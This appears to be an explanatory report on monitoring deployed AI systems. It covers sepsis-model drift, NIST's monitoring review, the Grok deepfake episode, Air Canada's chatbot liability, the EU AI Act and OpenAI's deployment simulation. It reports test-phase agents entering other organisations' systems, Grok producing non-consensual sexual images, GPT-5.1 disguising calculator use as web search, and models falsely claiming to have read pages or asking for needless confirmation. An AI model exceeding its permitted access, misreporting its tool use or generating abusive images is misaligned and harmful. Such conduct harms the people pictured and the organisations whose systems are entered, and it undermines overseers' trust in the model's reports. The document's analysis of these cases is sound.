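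By August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using the new version for live predictions, according to Epic. More than 100 organisations still used the old one, four years after the Michigan study. None of these studies measured whether either version saves lives.

### A new site, changed inputs and a changed relation

Statisticians write x for all the patient data a model uses, such as age, blood pressure and test results, and y for the outcome, here sepsis or no sepsis. P(x) describes how common each kind of patient is. P(y|x), read as "the probability of y given x", is the chance of sepsis for a patient with data x. The alarm's score is meant to rank patients by P(y|x).

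At a new site, either of these can differ from the developer's data on the first day. The hospital may treat more cancer patients, which changes P(x), or its laboratory may record a test differently, so the same entry means something else. This is not drift, because nothing has changed over time. A hospital can discover the problem before launch by running the model silently on its own patients, and can often reduce it by retraining. *RISED* (Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues, 2026) cites a model for predicting heavy bleeding after childbirth whose AUC was 0.60 on 87,662 deliveries elsewhere. Refitting the model to local data raised the AUC to 0.75.

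Input drift is a change in P(x) after launch. When COVID-19 reached the US in 2020, hospitals cancelled planned operations, and the patients who remained were sicker on average. *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals* (Wong, Cao and colleagues, 2021) compared alerts from the original model three weeks before and three weeks after the first COVID-19 case. The number of patients fell by 35%, but daily alerts rose by 43%, from 953 to 1,363. The share of patients who triggered an alert rose from 9% to 21%. Nurses at the University of Michigan complained, and the hospital paused the alerts in April 2020.

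The relation between inputs and outcomes, P(y|x), can change even if the mix of patients stays the same. For example, a fever with fast breathing might have suggested a bacterial infection in 2019 but COVID-19 in April 2020. The alarm would give patients with these symptoms the same score at both times, although the 2020 patient might need different treatment.

The pandemic could have caused both kinds of drift. Wong, Cao and colleagues did not measure accuracy, so we can't tell the two apart from their figures. A hospital needs to know which kind it has because the remedies differ. If only the mix of patients has changed, the scores may still be right, and the hospital may need more staff or a different threshold. If the readings now mean something else, the hospital has to retrain the model on recent patients or switch it off. A change in the mix can also reduce accuracy if it brings in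 kinds of patients who were rare in the model's training data.

### Measuring drift in the inputs

Engineers can measure a change in P(x) without knowing any outcomes, often with the population stability index. To compute it, they divide patients into groups and add up (a − e) ln(a/e) over all groups, where e is a group's expected share of patients, taken from an earlier period, a is its actual share in a recent period, and ln is the natural logarithm. Each term is positive whether the group grows or shrinks, so changes cannot cancel out.

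Suppose half of a hospital's patients were 65 or older when it launched a sepsis alarm. A year later, that share has risen to 70%.

- For the older group, (0.70 − 0.50) × ln(0.70/0.50) is about 0.067.
- For the younger group, (0.30 − 0.50) × ln(0.30/0.50) is about 0.102.

The index is the sum, about 0.17. Under a rule of thumb from credit scoring, values below 0.1 are stable and values above 0.25 indicate a large shift, so this hospital would probably want to look more closely.

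The index cannot show whether the model has become less accurate. Suppose sepsis occurs in 2% of the younger patients and 8% of the older ones, and the model estimates both risks correctly. The shift in age raises the hospital's overall sepsis rate from 5% to 6.2%, but the model is still right about both groups. If the age split instead stays at 50/50 and the risk for older patients rises to 12%, the model underestimates their risk by a third, even though the index is zero.

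The index also misses a poor fit at a new site if the hospital uses its own first month as the expected shares, because the model can be wrong from the start while the index stays near zero. If engineers check one input at a time, they can miss a change in combinations, such as low blood pressure becoming more common among young patients and less common among old ones. Small samples can raise the index even when the inputs haven't changed. With ten equal groups and only 100 patients a week, chance alone produces an index of about 0.09 on average.

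The rule of thumb can also mislead. When calculated from the share of patients who triggered sepsis alerts before and after COVID-19 arrived, the index is only about 0.1, at the edge of the rule's stable range. Yet one hospital had to turn the alarm off. The number of alerts per nurse would have been a more useful warning and simpler to calculate.

For a chatbot, engineers first have to choose the groups. The furniture retailer could sort customers' messages by topic and language and compare each group's share from week to week. This would reveal a sudden rise in questions about a new courier, but not whether the assistant was answering them correctly.

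### Why outcomes are hard to use

To detect a change in P(y|x), a hospital has to compare predictions with what happened to patients, which may mean waiting. Epic also sells a model that predicts whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days, and nobody can check those predictions for a month. Sepsis usually develops sooner, but someone still has to decide which patients had it, and the result depends on which definition of sepsis they use.

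The harder problem is that a useful alarm changes the outcomes it predicts. Suppose 100 of 1,000 patients trigger an alert. Without extra treatment, 30 of those 100 would develop sepsis, as would 20 of the other 900. Doctors respond to the alerts and prevent half of the 30 cases.

| | Doctors ignore the alerts | Doctors prevent 15 cases |
|---|---|---|
| Sepsis after an alert | 30 of 100 | 15 of 100 |
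| Sepsis without an alert | 20 of 900 | 20 of 900 |
| Share of alerts that look correct | 30% | 15% |
| Share of sepsis cases that had an alert | 60% | 43% |

The model gave the same scores in both columns, but its performance looks much worse in the column where it helped. A hospital that trusted these records might switch off an alarm that prevents 15 cases of sepsis per 1,000 patients. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) reports large errors of this kind in simulations. When an alarm raised the share of patients receiving treatment by 16 percentage points, the recorded share of correct alerts was about 65% too low.

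Alerts can also make a model look more accurate than it is. In the study by Wong, Currey and colleagues, a patient counted as having sepsis only if doctors had ordered both antibiotics and a culture, a laboratory test for infection. If an alert leads a doctor to order both, it can help create the diagnosis the model predicted. The researchers found no significant change in sepsis rates after the new version arrived, which is some reassurance. But the same hospitals had already been using alerts from the old version, so their earlier rates were also subject to this effect.

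Hospitals can avoid the problem before launch by running the alarm silently, as Mass General Brigham and Tufts did. After launch, they could withhold alerts from randomly chosen patients and evaluate the model on that group. This gives a reliable measure of the model's performance, but withholding alerts may put those patients at risk once staff rely on the alarm. Tracking deaths or infections across the hospital avoids that risk, but would not show whether disappointing results were due to the model, staff who ignored it or a bad flu season.

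Ansari and colleagues instead propose estimating the true share of correct alerts by subtracting C/P(A) from the recorded share, where C is the alarm's effect on the overall rate of sepsis and P(A) is the share of patients who trigger an alert. In the example, the alarm prevents 15 cases per 1,000 patients, so C is −0.015, and P(A) is 0.1. The corrected figure is 0.15 + 0.15, or 30%, which matches the true share.

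In the example we know that treatment prevented 15 cases, but a hospital would have to estimate this from records of treated and untreated patients. If doctors treated the sickest patients first, for reasons missing from the records, the estimate would be wrong. The method also handles only one prediction per patient, so it does not yet suit a sepsis alarm that updates its score every 15 minutes.

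The rate of sepsis among patients who never triggered an alert needs no correction, provided that the alarm affects treatment only through its alerts. This rate is 20 in 900 in both columns. If it rises, either the alarm is missing more cases or sepsis has become more common, and the hospital has good reason to investigate.

### What NIST learned about monitoring

Few developers seem to plan for monitoring after release. *Development and Validation of Echocardiography Artificial Intelligence Models* cites a finding that only about 9% of the healthcare AI models approved by the US Food and Drug Administration came with such plans.

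In March 2026 NIST published a broader review of the problem, *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (AI 800-4; Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026). To prepare it, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three online workshops in April and May 2025 and reviewed 87 papers. The workshops had 33 participants from federal agencies, 26 invited outside experts and 157 people from a larger consortium. These groups add up to 216 people, though the document also gives a total of over 250.

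Post-deployment monitoring means measuring how a system behaves after it enters production. Rao and colleagues sort it into six categories. The examples in the table are not theirs.

| Category | What it checks | Example of a problem |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the system still works as intended | A sepsis alarm that becomes less accurate |
| Operational | Whether service is consistent across the infrastructure | The servers that spoiled Claude's answers in 2025 |
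| Human factors | How people and the system affect each other | ChatGPT's flattery |
| Security | Whether attackers can exploit or misuse the system | Hidden instructions in an email to Copilot |
| Compliance | Whether the system follows laws, standards and policies | Use that breaks the developer's terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Wider effects on people | A small harm spread across thousands of patients |

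The categories overlap, since a server fault can also make a model's answers worse, but the list is still useful to an organisation that monitors only one or two of them. For example, a dashboard of response times and error rates would have shown nothing wrong with the sepsis alarm.

Workshop participants talked more about human factors, while a larger share of the papers dealt with security. Rao and colleagues think human factors may be relatively underexplored. The Oxford trial of medical chatbots supports this view, since much of the models' knowledge did not reach its participants.

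The most basic gap is the lack of trusted guidelines and standards for monitoring methods. Organisations don't know which tools work, what to measure or how much a result can change before they should act. They often lack reliable answers to compare a system's output with. Logs may be spread across many services, and reading them can invade users' privacy. The same privacy concern slowed Anthropic's search for its server faults. Monitoring also requires money and skilled staff, and participants complained that customers have little reason to pay for it.

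The document reports these problems without solving them. It draws on published papers and near-verbatim notes of participants' comments, so it shows what specialists worry about but does not measure how often monitoring fails. It focuses on generative AI, but its questions about responsibility, timing and incidents apply just as well to the sepsis alarm.

### Who should monitor, and how often

Workshop participants asked repeatedly who should do the monitoring and who should fix any problems found. Rao and colleagues leave both questions open, partly because nobody sees the whole system. Epic knows how its model works and could compare hundreds of hospitals. Each hospital has the patients' records and knows when it has changed a laboratory test or opened a cancer ward. Nurses know when the alerts have become unbearable, and at Michigan they were the first to raise the problem.

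The hospital has to do most of the checking, because it has the outcome data and can switch the alarm off. But the published tests come mainly from large academic health systems with their own researchers, and a small hospital may have nobody who can repeat them. Epic could help by supplying a standard test with every model and publishing the results by type of hospital. It should not be the only one to evaluate its models, because its original figures differed greatly from those that outsiders found.

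Participants also asked how often to monitor, and one asked, "Does continuous really mean continuous?" *SMART*, a proposal for documenting medical AI, includes an example plan with quarterly reviews. Under that plan, the hospital would validate the model again if its AUC fell below 0.72 or the condition's prevalence changed by more than 10%. Clear limits like these are better than a general promise to monitor the model, but a quarterly review would have been too slow in 2020, when the share of patients with alerts more than doubled within weeks.

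More frequent reviews do not always help, because outcomes accumulate slowly. Suppose a hospital has 30 sepsis cases a month and its alarm catches 60% of them on average. The monthly figure will often vary between about 43% and 77% by chance alone. A manager who reacted to every bad month would keep adjusting an alarm whose performance had not changed. With 300 cases, the range narrows to between about 54% and 66%, but collecting them takes ten months.

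For this reason, *Towards Auditing AI Systems in the Wild* (Vadlamani, Srinivasan and Parthasarathy, 2026) suggests treating monitoring as a statistical problem. An organisation would set a limit, such as missing no more than half of all sepsis cases, and keep estimating the risk that the system has exceeded it.

How often a hospital should check the model depends on what it is measuring. It can count alerts every day, since this doesn't require knowing patients' outcomes, and check accuracy whenever it has enough cases. It should also retest the model after any event that could change the patients or the records, such as an epidemic, a merger or a software update.

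### How incidents are shared

When one hospital finds a fault, others with the same model need to hear about it. Rao and colleagues found that the arrangements for sharing this information were immature. Participants did not know where to report bad behaviour by a model, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw. Several public databases collect AI incidents, but each uses its own criteria, and participants thought such monitoring relied too much on news coverage. Companies have little incentive to report their own failures, because doing so can expose them to lawsuits or reveal trade secrets. Activity logs may also contain personal data that a company cannot legally share without consent.

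Better reporting rules would help more with failures that someone can recognise, such as a deleted database, than with the sepsis alarm. Each of the 1,709 cases the alarm missed at Michigan could look like an ordinary difficult diagnosis, with no incident for a nurse or doctor to report. Researchers discovered the failure only when they compared tens of thousands of scores with what later happened to the patients. Other hospitals learned of it from a medical journal in 2021, three years after Epic released the model.

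## Misuse by the public and legal responsibility: Grok's image editing

Grok, a chatbot made by Elon Musk's AI company xAI, has its own account on the social network X. In late December 2025, X users began asking that account to alter photographs of real people to show them undressed or in sexual poses. Most of the people pictured were women, and some were children. Grok posted the results publicly, so its failures were visible from the start, unlike the sepsis alarm's, which were hidden in patients' records.

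No server had failed, and no attacker had hidden instructions in a document. Ordinary users asked for harmful images and got them.

### How the misuse spread and what xAI restricted

The feature launched in late December, according to Harrison Dupré (2026) in *X Seems Legitimately Shaken by These Child Sex Allegations*. On 31 December Musk shared a picture that Grok had made of him in a bikini, and interest rose sharply. Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026), in the New York Times investigation *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, found that Grok's account posted more than 4.4 million images between that day and 8 January, compared with 311,762 in the previous nine days.

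xAI, which owned X at the time, then restricted the feature in steps.

| Date in 2026 | Restriction | What remained possible |
|---|---|---|
| 8 or 9 January | Grok's X account made images only for paying users | Paying users could still undress people, and the website and app were unaffected |
| 14 January | The account stopped making images of real people in revealing clothing | It still produced some tight-fitting clothes, and the website and app still made sexual images in private |
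| 19 March | Image tools on the website and app became available only to subscribers | Sexual deepfakes (realistic fake images of real people) were still on the website in June |

The first restriction greatly reduced the number of images, according to Conger and colleagues. Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images* criticizes the restriction for merely turning the problem into a premium feature. The criticism is fair, because the woman in an image is no better off if the person who made it paid to do so. Futurism notes that Grok's website meanwhile continued to generate more graphic images for free.

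The second restriction targeted the clothes described in news reports, but the harm comes from sexualising a real person without consent. Software cannot determine from a photograph whether the person consented. A ban on altering any picture of a real person would have been easier to enforce, but it would also have blocked harmless edits such as brightening a family portrait.

In June, Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) reported that Wired had found dozens of sexual deepfakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website. Guides to bypassing the restrictions were circulating publicly.

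### How many images there were

Two organisations made separate estimates. The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH) is a non-profit that researches and campaigns against online abuse.

| | New York Times | CCDH |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 31 December to 8 January | 29 December to 8 January |
| Images Grok posted | 4.4 million | about 4.6 million |
| Images examined | 525,000 | 20,000, chosen at random |
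| What counted | Sexualised images of women | Sexualised images of men, women or children |
| Share of images | at least 41% | 65% |
| Estimated total | 1.8 million | 3.0 million |

The Times used one AI model to find images containing women and another to decide whether they were sexual, then checked a selection by hand. The CCDH also used AI to sort its sample. The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* gives the CCDH's count as 12,995 out of 20,000, or 65%. For a random sample of that size, the sampling error is less than one percentage point. The results depend far more on what each organization counted. The CCDH included anyone in underwear or swimwear, while the Times left out men and children and describes its own figure as conservative.

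The CCDH found 101 sexualised images of children in its sample, or about one in 200, and estimated a total of more than 23,000. This estimate is less certain because it depends on so few images, but if the labels are right, the true total is probably between 19,000 and 28,000. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act*, restates the estimate as "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse. Some of the images may not meet the legal definition, which varies between countries, but it would be a very serious failure if even a small fraction did.

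A third analysis, by the researcher Genevieve Oh, covered 24 hours in early January and counted about 6,700 sexualised images an hour, or 160,000 a day. The Times's estimate works out at 200,000 a day, and all three analyses found roughly the same scale. However, TechSpot reports that Oh classed 85% of Grok's images as sexualised, a much higher share than either of the other analyses found.

None of these counts measured consent. Engadget points out that the CCDH did not look at users' requests, so it could not separate altered photographs of real people from images of invented ones. Some users also edited pictures of themselves, as Musk did. But if only one in ten of the Times's 1.8 million images showed a real woman who had not consented, that would still be 180,000 in nine days. By comparison, Mr. Deepfakes, one of the largest forums for such material, hosted 43,000 videos at its peak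 in 2023.

### Why a closed trial would not have shown this

If a company gave an image editor like this to 200 of its employees for a month, they would probably use it to brighten holiday photos or add hats to pictures of colleagues. Because they know their employer can see what they do, few would try to undress a stranger in a photo. The model might produce such an image, but the trial would not reveal this unless someone asked for one.

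Any X user could have Grok alter the photograph in a stranger's post by replying to it, often under a false name. Because Grok answered in public, each image humiliated the person in it and showed other users what the feature could do. Imran Ahmed, who runs the CCDH, told the Times that earlier tools for making such pictures "have never had the distribution, ease of use or the integration" that Grok had.

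Grok's image editing could harm people who used neither Grok nor X. According to a lawsuit by three teenagers in Tennessee, described by Harrison Dupré, abusers used photographs of one of them from a school yearbook and a homecoming dance. A girl in that position has never accepted the product's terms and cannot change a setting to protect herself. She may not know the edited image exists until a classmate sees it.

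Her interests are also missing from the figures that product teams usually watch. On 6 January, X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history and did not mention the images. ChatGPT's flattery had also looked like a success in figures that recorded only what users liked.

Companies can avoid much of this risk in how they design a feature. The furniture retailer might let customers upload a photo of their living room to see how a sofa would look in it. If the tool can add only furniture and shows the result only to the customer, a malicious user has very few ways to misuse it.

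### Whether xAI could have foreseen it

Apps that undress people in photographs had existed for years before December 2025, and X users had already used Grok for this in May. In August xAI introduced a "Spicy Mode" intended for adult content, according to TechSpot. IT-Online reports that the European Commission sent X questions about Grok on 19 September, partly about antisemitic posts Grok had made that summer. A red team like Microsoft's would probably have tested on its first day whether Grok would undress people in photographs.

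The EU's Digital Services Act also requires X, as a very large platform, to assess the dangers of its services every year. Vergnolle, who has studied X's three reports, writes that none of them assessed Grok. One described child sexual abuse material as a "highly adversarial area" but classed its spread as a "low risk item". She also cites a press report that Grok's safety team had two or three people for most of 2025, when the chatbot had tens of millions of users.

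xAI needed to foresee only the type of misuse, not its scale, to justify a safeguard. Nobody could have predicted in early December how big the trend would become, because the fourteenfold increase followed a post by the company's owner and social media trends are hard to forecast. But a safeguard that refuses to undress people in images would have been worth having even at a hundredth of the volume.

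Oregon and Virginia sued SpaceX, which now owns xAI, in November 2026. They allege that it weakened Grok's safeguards on purpose to attract users. No court has ruled on this allegation. SpaceX replied that the people responsible had worked "aggressively to circumvent our safeguards" and that it had acted promptly. Users may have circumvented safeguards in some later cases, but in early January they only had to ask a public account.

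### Who answers for the images

In January, X said that anyone who used Grok to make illegal content would face the same consequences as someone who uploaded it. In July, xAI sued a user whom it accused of making sexual images of children. A good argument for this approach is that the user chooses the victim and knows what he is doing, and people do not usually blame the maker of a photo editor for what its customers make with it.

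The comparison with a photo editor is weak, though, because Grok made the picture itself, posted it from its own account and could have refused. Pursuing millions of individual users is also impractical, especially when many are anonymous. Companies can help the police by reporting these users, but Harrison Dupré writes that the American centre that receives such reports found more than 90% of xAI's unusable because they lacked key information.

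On 11 June, Canada's privacy commissioner announced that X and xAI had broken federal privacy law by launching the tool without proper safeguards (Office of the Privacy Commissioner of Canada, *Privacy Commissioner of Canada investigation into the Grok chatbot and sexualized deepfakes*, 2026). In the commissioner's view, a company that provides the service for making deepfakes is responsible for them (JURIST, *Canada privacy watchdog says Grok generates explicit deepfakes without users’ valid consent*, 2026). Samra, a lawyer at Gowling WLG, concludes that AI developers may be accountable for foreseeable misuse as well as intended uses.

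### What the regulators have achieved

Indonesia, Malaysia and the Philippines acted fastest, blocking Grok within a week of one another in January. All three had restored access by 1 February, after X or xAI promised or introduced new safeguards. A block works immediately, but it also cuts off everyone who uses the chatbot harmlessly.

The Canadian commissioner cannot issue orders or fines. He recommended that X suspend Grok's function until it had comprehensive safeguards, according to JURIST. The companies disputed his findings but agreed to send him quarterly reports and independent audits until the problem is fully resolved. BetaKit's *Elon Musk’s X continues to violate Canadian privacy law with Grok deepfakes* quotes the complaint that the new measures should have been in place "at the outset, not after the fact".

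On 26 March, in a case brought by the non-profit Offlimits, a judge in Amsterdam banned Grok from generating images that undress Dutch residents without their explicit consent. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, X may not offer Grok's functionality on its platform while people can still use it to make illegal images. The penalty for non-compliance is €100,000 a day, up to €10 million. Offlimits (2026), which won the case, argues that the ban effectively applies worldwide because Grok does not check where the people in photographs live, but the order itself protects people in the Netherlands.

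Ofcom, Britain's communications regulator, opened an investigation on 12 January but soon explained that it could examine only part of the problem (Ofcom, 2026). The Online Safety Act applies to X because it covers images that users share with one another. It generally does not cover images that a chatbot makes for one person in private, unless they are pornographic, in which case the main requirement is an age check. Ofcom therefore could not investigate the creation of illegal images by the separate Grok app. Under a different law, it has been a crime since 6 February to create or request an intimate image of someone without their consent.

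According to Digital Policy Alert, Ofcom's researchers also ran their own tests of X and Grok in February and March, using accounts and devices that Ofcom controlled. In October, Ofcom narrowed the case to illegal content, according to its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026). It had found that some accounts without age checks could reach pornography on X, but X had fixed this fault, which was not directly related to the reports about Grok. Ofcom has made no findings about the Grok images. If it finds a breach, it can fine the company up to £18 million or 10% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

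The European Commission's case, announced on 26 January in *Commission investigates Grok and X's recommender systems under the Digital Services Act* (2026), is also unfinished. The Commission is examining, among other things, whether X sent it a special risk assessment before adding Grok's functions to the network. The Digital Services Act requires one when a new function has a critical impact on a platform's risks. It is one of the few laws that regulate the move into production, so the decision will matter to other platforms that add AI features. Vergnolle thinks X could not leave Grok out of its assessments, because Grok is either part of X or closely tied to it.

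Data protection authorities have also opened inquiries. Ireland's Data Protection Commission (2026), which supervises X's handling of personal data in the EU, opened one in February, two weeks after Britain's Information Commissioner did. In France, where the case is criminal, police searched X's Paris offices, and Musk did not attend a hearing in April.

Clubic reports that SpaceX, in documents for its stock market listing, estimated the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million. But nearly a year after the images appeared, the restrictions xAI introduced in January under public pressure have probably done more to curb misuse than any ruling.

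### When a wrong answer becomes a liability

Most organisations that deploy a chatbot are less likely to face a case like Grok's than one like *Moffatt v. Air Canada*, which a small-claims tribunal in British Columbia decided in February 2024.

After his grandmother died in November 2022, Jake Moffatt visited Air Canada's website to book a flight to Toronto. The site's chatbot told him that he could buy a ticket at the normal price and apply for the lower bereavement fare within 90 days. But the airline did not give that discount after a trip, according to another page on its website, which the chatbot had linked to in its answer. Moffatt bought tickets, flew and asked for the difference. Air Canada refused, though it later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

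The tribunal treated the case as negligent misrepresentation. For such a claim to succeed, a customer has to show five things:

- The company owed the customer a duty of care, which Air Canada did because it was selling him a service.
- The company's statement was untrue or misleading.
- The company was careless in making it. Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that the chatbot was accurate.
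- The customer reasonably relied on it. Moffatt had no reason to think that one part of the website was less reliable than another.
- The customer lost money as a result.

Air Canada became liable for the wrong answer only when Moffatt bought tickets because of it. The tribunal awarded him about C$650 for the fare difference, plus interest and fees.

Air Canada argued that it was not liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said this amounted to treating the chatbot as a separate legal entity and called it "a remarkable submission". It considered a company responsible for everything on its website, whether on an ordinary page or from a chatbot.

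The decision does not bind other courts, and Air Canada gave the tribunal little information about its chatbot. A company that could prove it had tested its chatbot carefully might have a better defence on the third point. The furniture retailer should therefore keep its 1,000 graded chats and a record of what it corrected.

The retailer can also estimate how much errors might cost it. Its test could not rule out 24 serious errors a day. If customers relied on one in ten of those errors and lost £100 each time, the claims would come to £240 a day, or almost £90,000 a year. The shop could probably afford that, and honouring a mistaken promise would usually cost less than disputing it.

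The women in Grok's images could not bring this kind of claim, because they had not relied on anything the chatbot told them, and many had no dealings with xAI. They have to use privacy law, criminal law or laws on defective products instead, and how those apply to AI is less settled.

### What the EU AI Act requires after release

The EU's 2024 AI Act goes beyond compensation and requires some companies to look for harm after release. These duties mainly apply to "high-risk" systems, such as programs that screen job applicants or decide who gets a loan, and AI used as a safety component in regulated products.

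The company that develops a high-risk system must have a plan for monitoring it throughout its life after deployment, which the Act calls post-market monitoring. Organisations that use the system must watch how it works, keep its logs for at least six months and tell the developer about problems. The Act does not prescribe a method, so a hospital and its supplier would still have to choose among the measures for detecting drift.

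Developers must also report serious incidents to national authorities. These include deaths, serious damage to health, property or the environment, major disruption of critical infrastructure, and breaches of laws that protect fundamental rights. Developers usually have 15 days to report after they learn of an incident, but only ten days for a death and two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure or a widespread breach.

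Most of this is not yet in effect. The high-risk rules were due to start on 2 August 2026, but EU legislators postponed them that year because the technical standards companies needed were not ready.

| Duty | Who has it | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Monitoring and incident reports for listed high-risk uses, such as hiring | Developers and users of the system | Postponed to 2 December 2027 |
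| The same for AI in regulated products, such as lifts | Developers and users of the system | Postponed to 2 August 2028 |
| Telling people that they are talking to an AI system | Developers of chatbots | In force since 2 August 2026 |
| Assessing and reducing serious risks, and reporting serious incidents | Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models | In force since August 2025, enforceable since 2 August 2026 |
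| Ban on AI tools for undressing people | Developers and users | In force since 2 December 2026 |

Other laws still apply to high-risk systems during the delay. Medical software, for example, already has to meet the EU's rules for medical devices, which include reporting serious incidents. But for another year, a company that uses AI to sort job applications has no duty under the AI Act to monitor the system.

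The high-risk rules would have done little about Grok even without the delay, because general image editors are not on the high-risk list. The new ban fills that gap. Vergnolle doubts that Europe needed another rule when it had not yet enforced the ones that already applied to X. Her doubt is reasonable, though the ban also covers small apps outside the large platforms.

The rules for general-purpose models are further along. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents from a developer, evaluate its model, and order the developer to reduce a risk or take the model off the market. It can also fine the developer up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Models on sale before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

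### Whether the law reaches testing

In summer 2026, AI agents that OpenAI and Anthropic were testing gained access to other organisations' systems. OpenAI's agent entered those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and Anthropic's entered those of three other organisations.

*'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that both companies gave the Commission documents voluntarily, but that its AI Office found them insufficient and sent formal requests for information. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner in charge of technology, did not name the companies but said that the first requests under the new powers dealt with security, outside evaluation and how developers monitor the use of their models. One question is whether developers run their models in environments the models cannot escape.

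Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) described this as an investigation of both companies. The Commission has been more cautious. Stanciuc (2026), in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom*, quotes a spokesperson as saying it had "only sent requests for information" and was assessing the replies. According to the same article, Bloomberg's sources expected formal proceedings in December or January. The Commission also wanted to know whether any affected organisations were based in the EU.

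The legal dispute is about the AI Act's exemption for research, testing or development of a model before the developer puts it on the market. Lawyers who doubt the Commission's case point out that both incidents happened during tests. They can also argue that the exemption exists to let developers study dangerous behaviour before the public is exposed to it. If a failed test can lead to a fine, companies may run fewer difficult tests or be slower to disclose what went wrong. OpenAI and Anthropic had both announced these incidents themselves.

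People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The Act gives this view some support because it requires developers of the most powerful models to assess serious risks from developing a model, as well as from selling or using it. That duty would mean little if everything before release were exempt. The exemption also does not cover testing in real-world conditions, but the Act defines this as a planned trial outside the laboratory, and neither company planned for its agent to reach other people's systems.

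A company testing a model that it already sold would find it hard to invoke the exemption for work before release. For an unreleased model, the lawyers' reading seems closer to the wording of the exemption, but the Commission's reading better explains the duty to assess risks from development.

If the lawyers are right, the organisations whose systems the agents entered could still rely on other laws, such as those against unauthorised computer access. But those laws generally apply only after a break-in and do not require a developer to show beforehand that its test environment is secure.

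## Predicting behaviour before release: OpenAI's deployment simulation

To assess a model's risks before release, a developer needs to know how often users will encounter each fault, but most tests don't measure this. In June 2026 OpenAI published a method for estimating it, called deployment simulation. A new model answers messages from old conversations, and researchers count how often it misbehaves. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* explains the method and reports tests of it on four versions of GPT-5.

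### Five steps and an example

1. Sample real conversations. The researchers choose user messages at random from traffic with the current model. They keep each conversation up to the chosen message and delete the rest.
2. Let the new model write the next reply.
3. Search the replies for new faults. An automated audit looks for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on the researchers' list.
4. Estimate the rate of each fault. The researchers write grading instructions for every fault on the list and then stop changing them. Another model applies the instructions, and the share of replies it flags is the forecast.
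5. Check the estimates after release. The same grader goes through real conversations with the new model, and the researchers compare the two rates.

Few safety tests include anything like the last step. If a red team never estimated how common a fault would be, there is no prediction to check after release.

The method uses messages from real people, so it avoids the main weakness of the simulated patients in the Oxford trial. But it stops after one reply, so it can't show how the user would have responded to it. In OpenAI's early experiments, simulating more turns did not noticeably improve the estimates.

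Suppose a developer replays 200,000 conversations and finds 120 replies in which the new model claims to have read a web page that it never opened. The forecast is 60 such replies per 100,000 conversations. The table compares this forecast with the actual rate after release, and does the same for needless requests for confirmation.

| Rate per 100,000 replies | False claims about web pages | Needless requests for confirmation |
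|---|---|---|
| Old model | 40 | 50 |
| Forecast for the new model | 60 | 75 |
| New model after release | 90 | 52 |
| Error of the forecast | factor of 1.5 | factor of 1.4 |
| Error if the developer had assumed no change | factor of 2.3 | factor of 1.04 |

The two forecasts have errors of about the same size. The forecast for false claims is still more accurate than assuming that nothing will change, but the one for needless requests is less accurate than that assumption because the rate hardly changed. Forecasts with errors of this size are therefore useful mainly when a new model behaves very differently from the old one.

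Chance adds further error, especially for rare faults. With 120 flagged replies, the estimated rate is uncertain by about 18% in either direction. With four, the true rate could plausibly be from about a quarter of the estimate to two and a half times the estimate.

### What the forecasts got right

The researchers analysed about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, after removing information that could identify users. The sample included only people who let OpenAI use their data to improve its models. It excluded business customers on ChatGPT Enterprise, developers using the API and any conversation with an attached file, so the results may not apply to those uses.

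The researchers tracked 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern content, such as harassment or help with violent crime, and nine concern conduct, such as inventing a tool's results. Sycophancy, the reason OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update, has no category of its own, although two categories cover emotional dependence and the reinforcement of delusions.

For nine of the content categories, OpenAI already had tests made of real messages that had caused earlier models to misbehave. The researchers compared these tests with the simulation over three releases, which gave 27 cases. In 13 of them, the real rate of misbehaviour rose or fell at least 1.5-fold. The simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of those 13 cases, and the older tests did so in seven.

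The older tests did a little better than this suggests. Three of their six misses concerned extremism, where they had found no violations in any model and so predicted no direction. In the 14 cases with smaller changes, they predicted the direction correctly nine times and the simulation did so eight times. Large changes matter most to a release decision, but a developer learns which changes were large only after releasing the model.

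OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026), a shorter account of the research, reports that forecasts were off by a median factor of 1.5. For a fault with a true rate of 10 per 100,000, a typical forecast would be about 15 or 7, which is precise enough to tell a rare fault from a common one. The strong correlation between forecast and actual rates, 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, is less impressive than it looks because some faults are more than a hundred times as common as others. Even last year's rates would probably correlate well with this year's.

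GPT-5.1 had a fault that OpenAI calls calculator hacking, in which the model used its web browser to do sums while behaving as if it had searched for something. When the researchers later simulated the model's release, the audit in the third step found the fault. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it concerns one fairly common fault that OpenAI already knew about.

### Where the forecasts failed

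For the most demanding test, on GPT-5.4, the researchers preregistered their forecasts and scoring rules, recording them before seeing the outcomes. They predicted that the simulation would beat the assumption that every rate would stay the same as with GPT-5.2, but the results did not support this prediction.

The score for each category measures how surprising the real outcome was, given the forecast. If the forecast rate is p and the grader flags K of N real replies, the score is −[K ln p + (N − K) ln(1 − p)]/N, and lower is better. The simulation scored better in 11 of 20 categories but slightly worse on average. The p-value was 0.66, which means that if the two methods were equally good, chance would give the simulation a result at least this favourable about two times in three.

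A few common faults largely decided the average, as some of the forecasts show.

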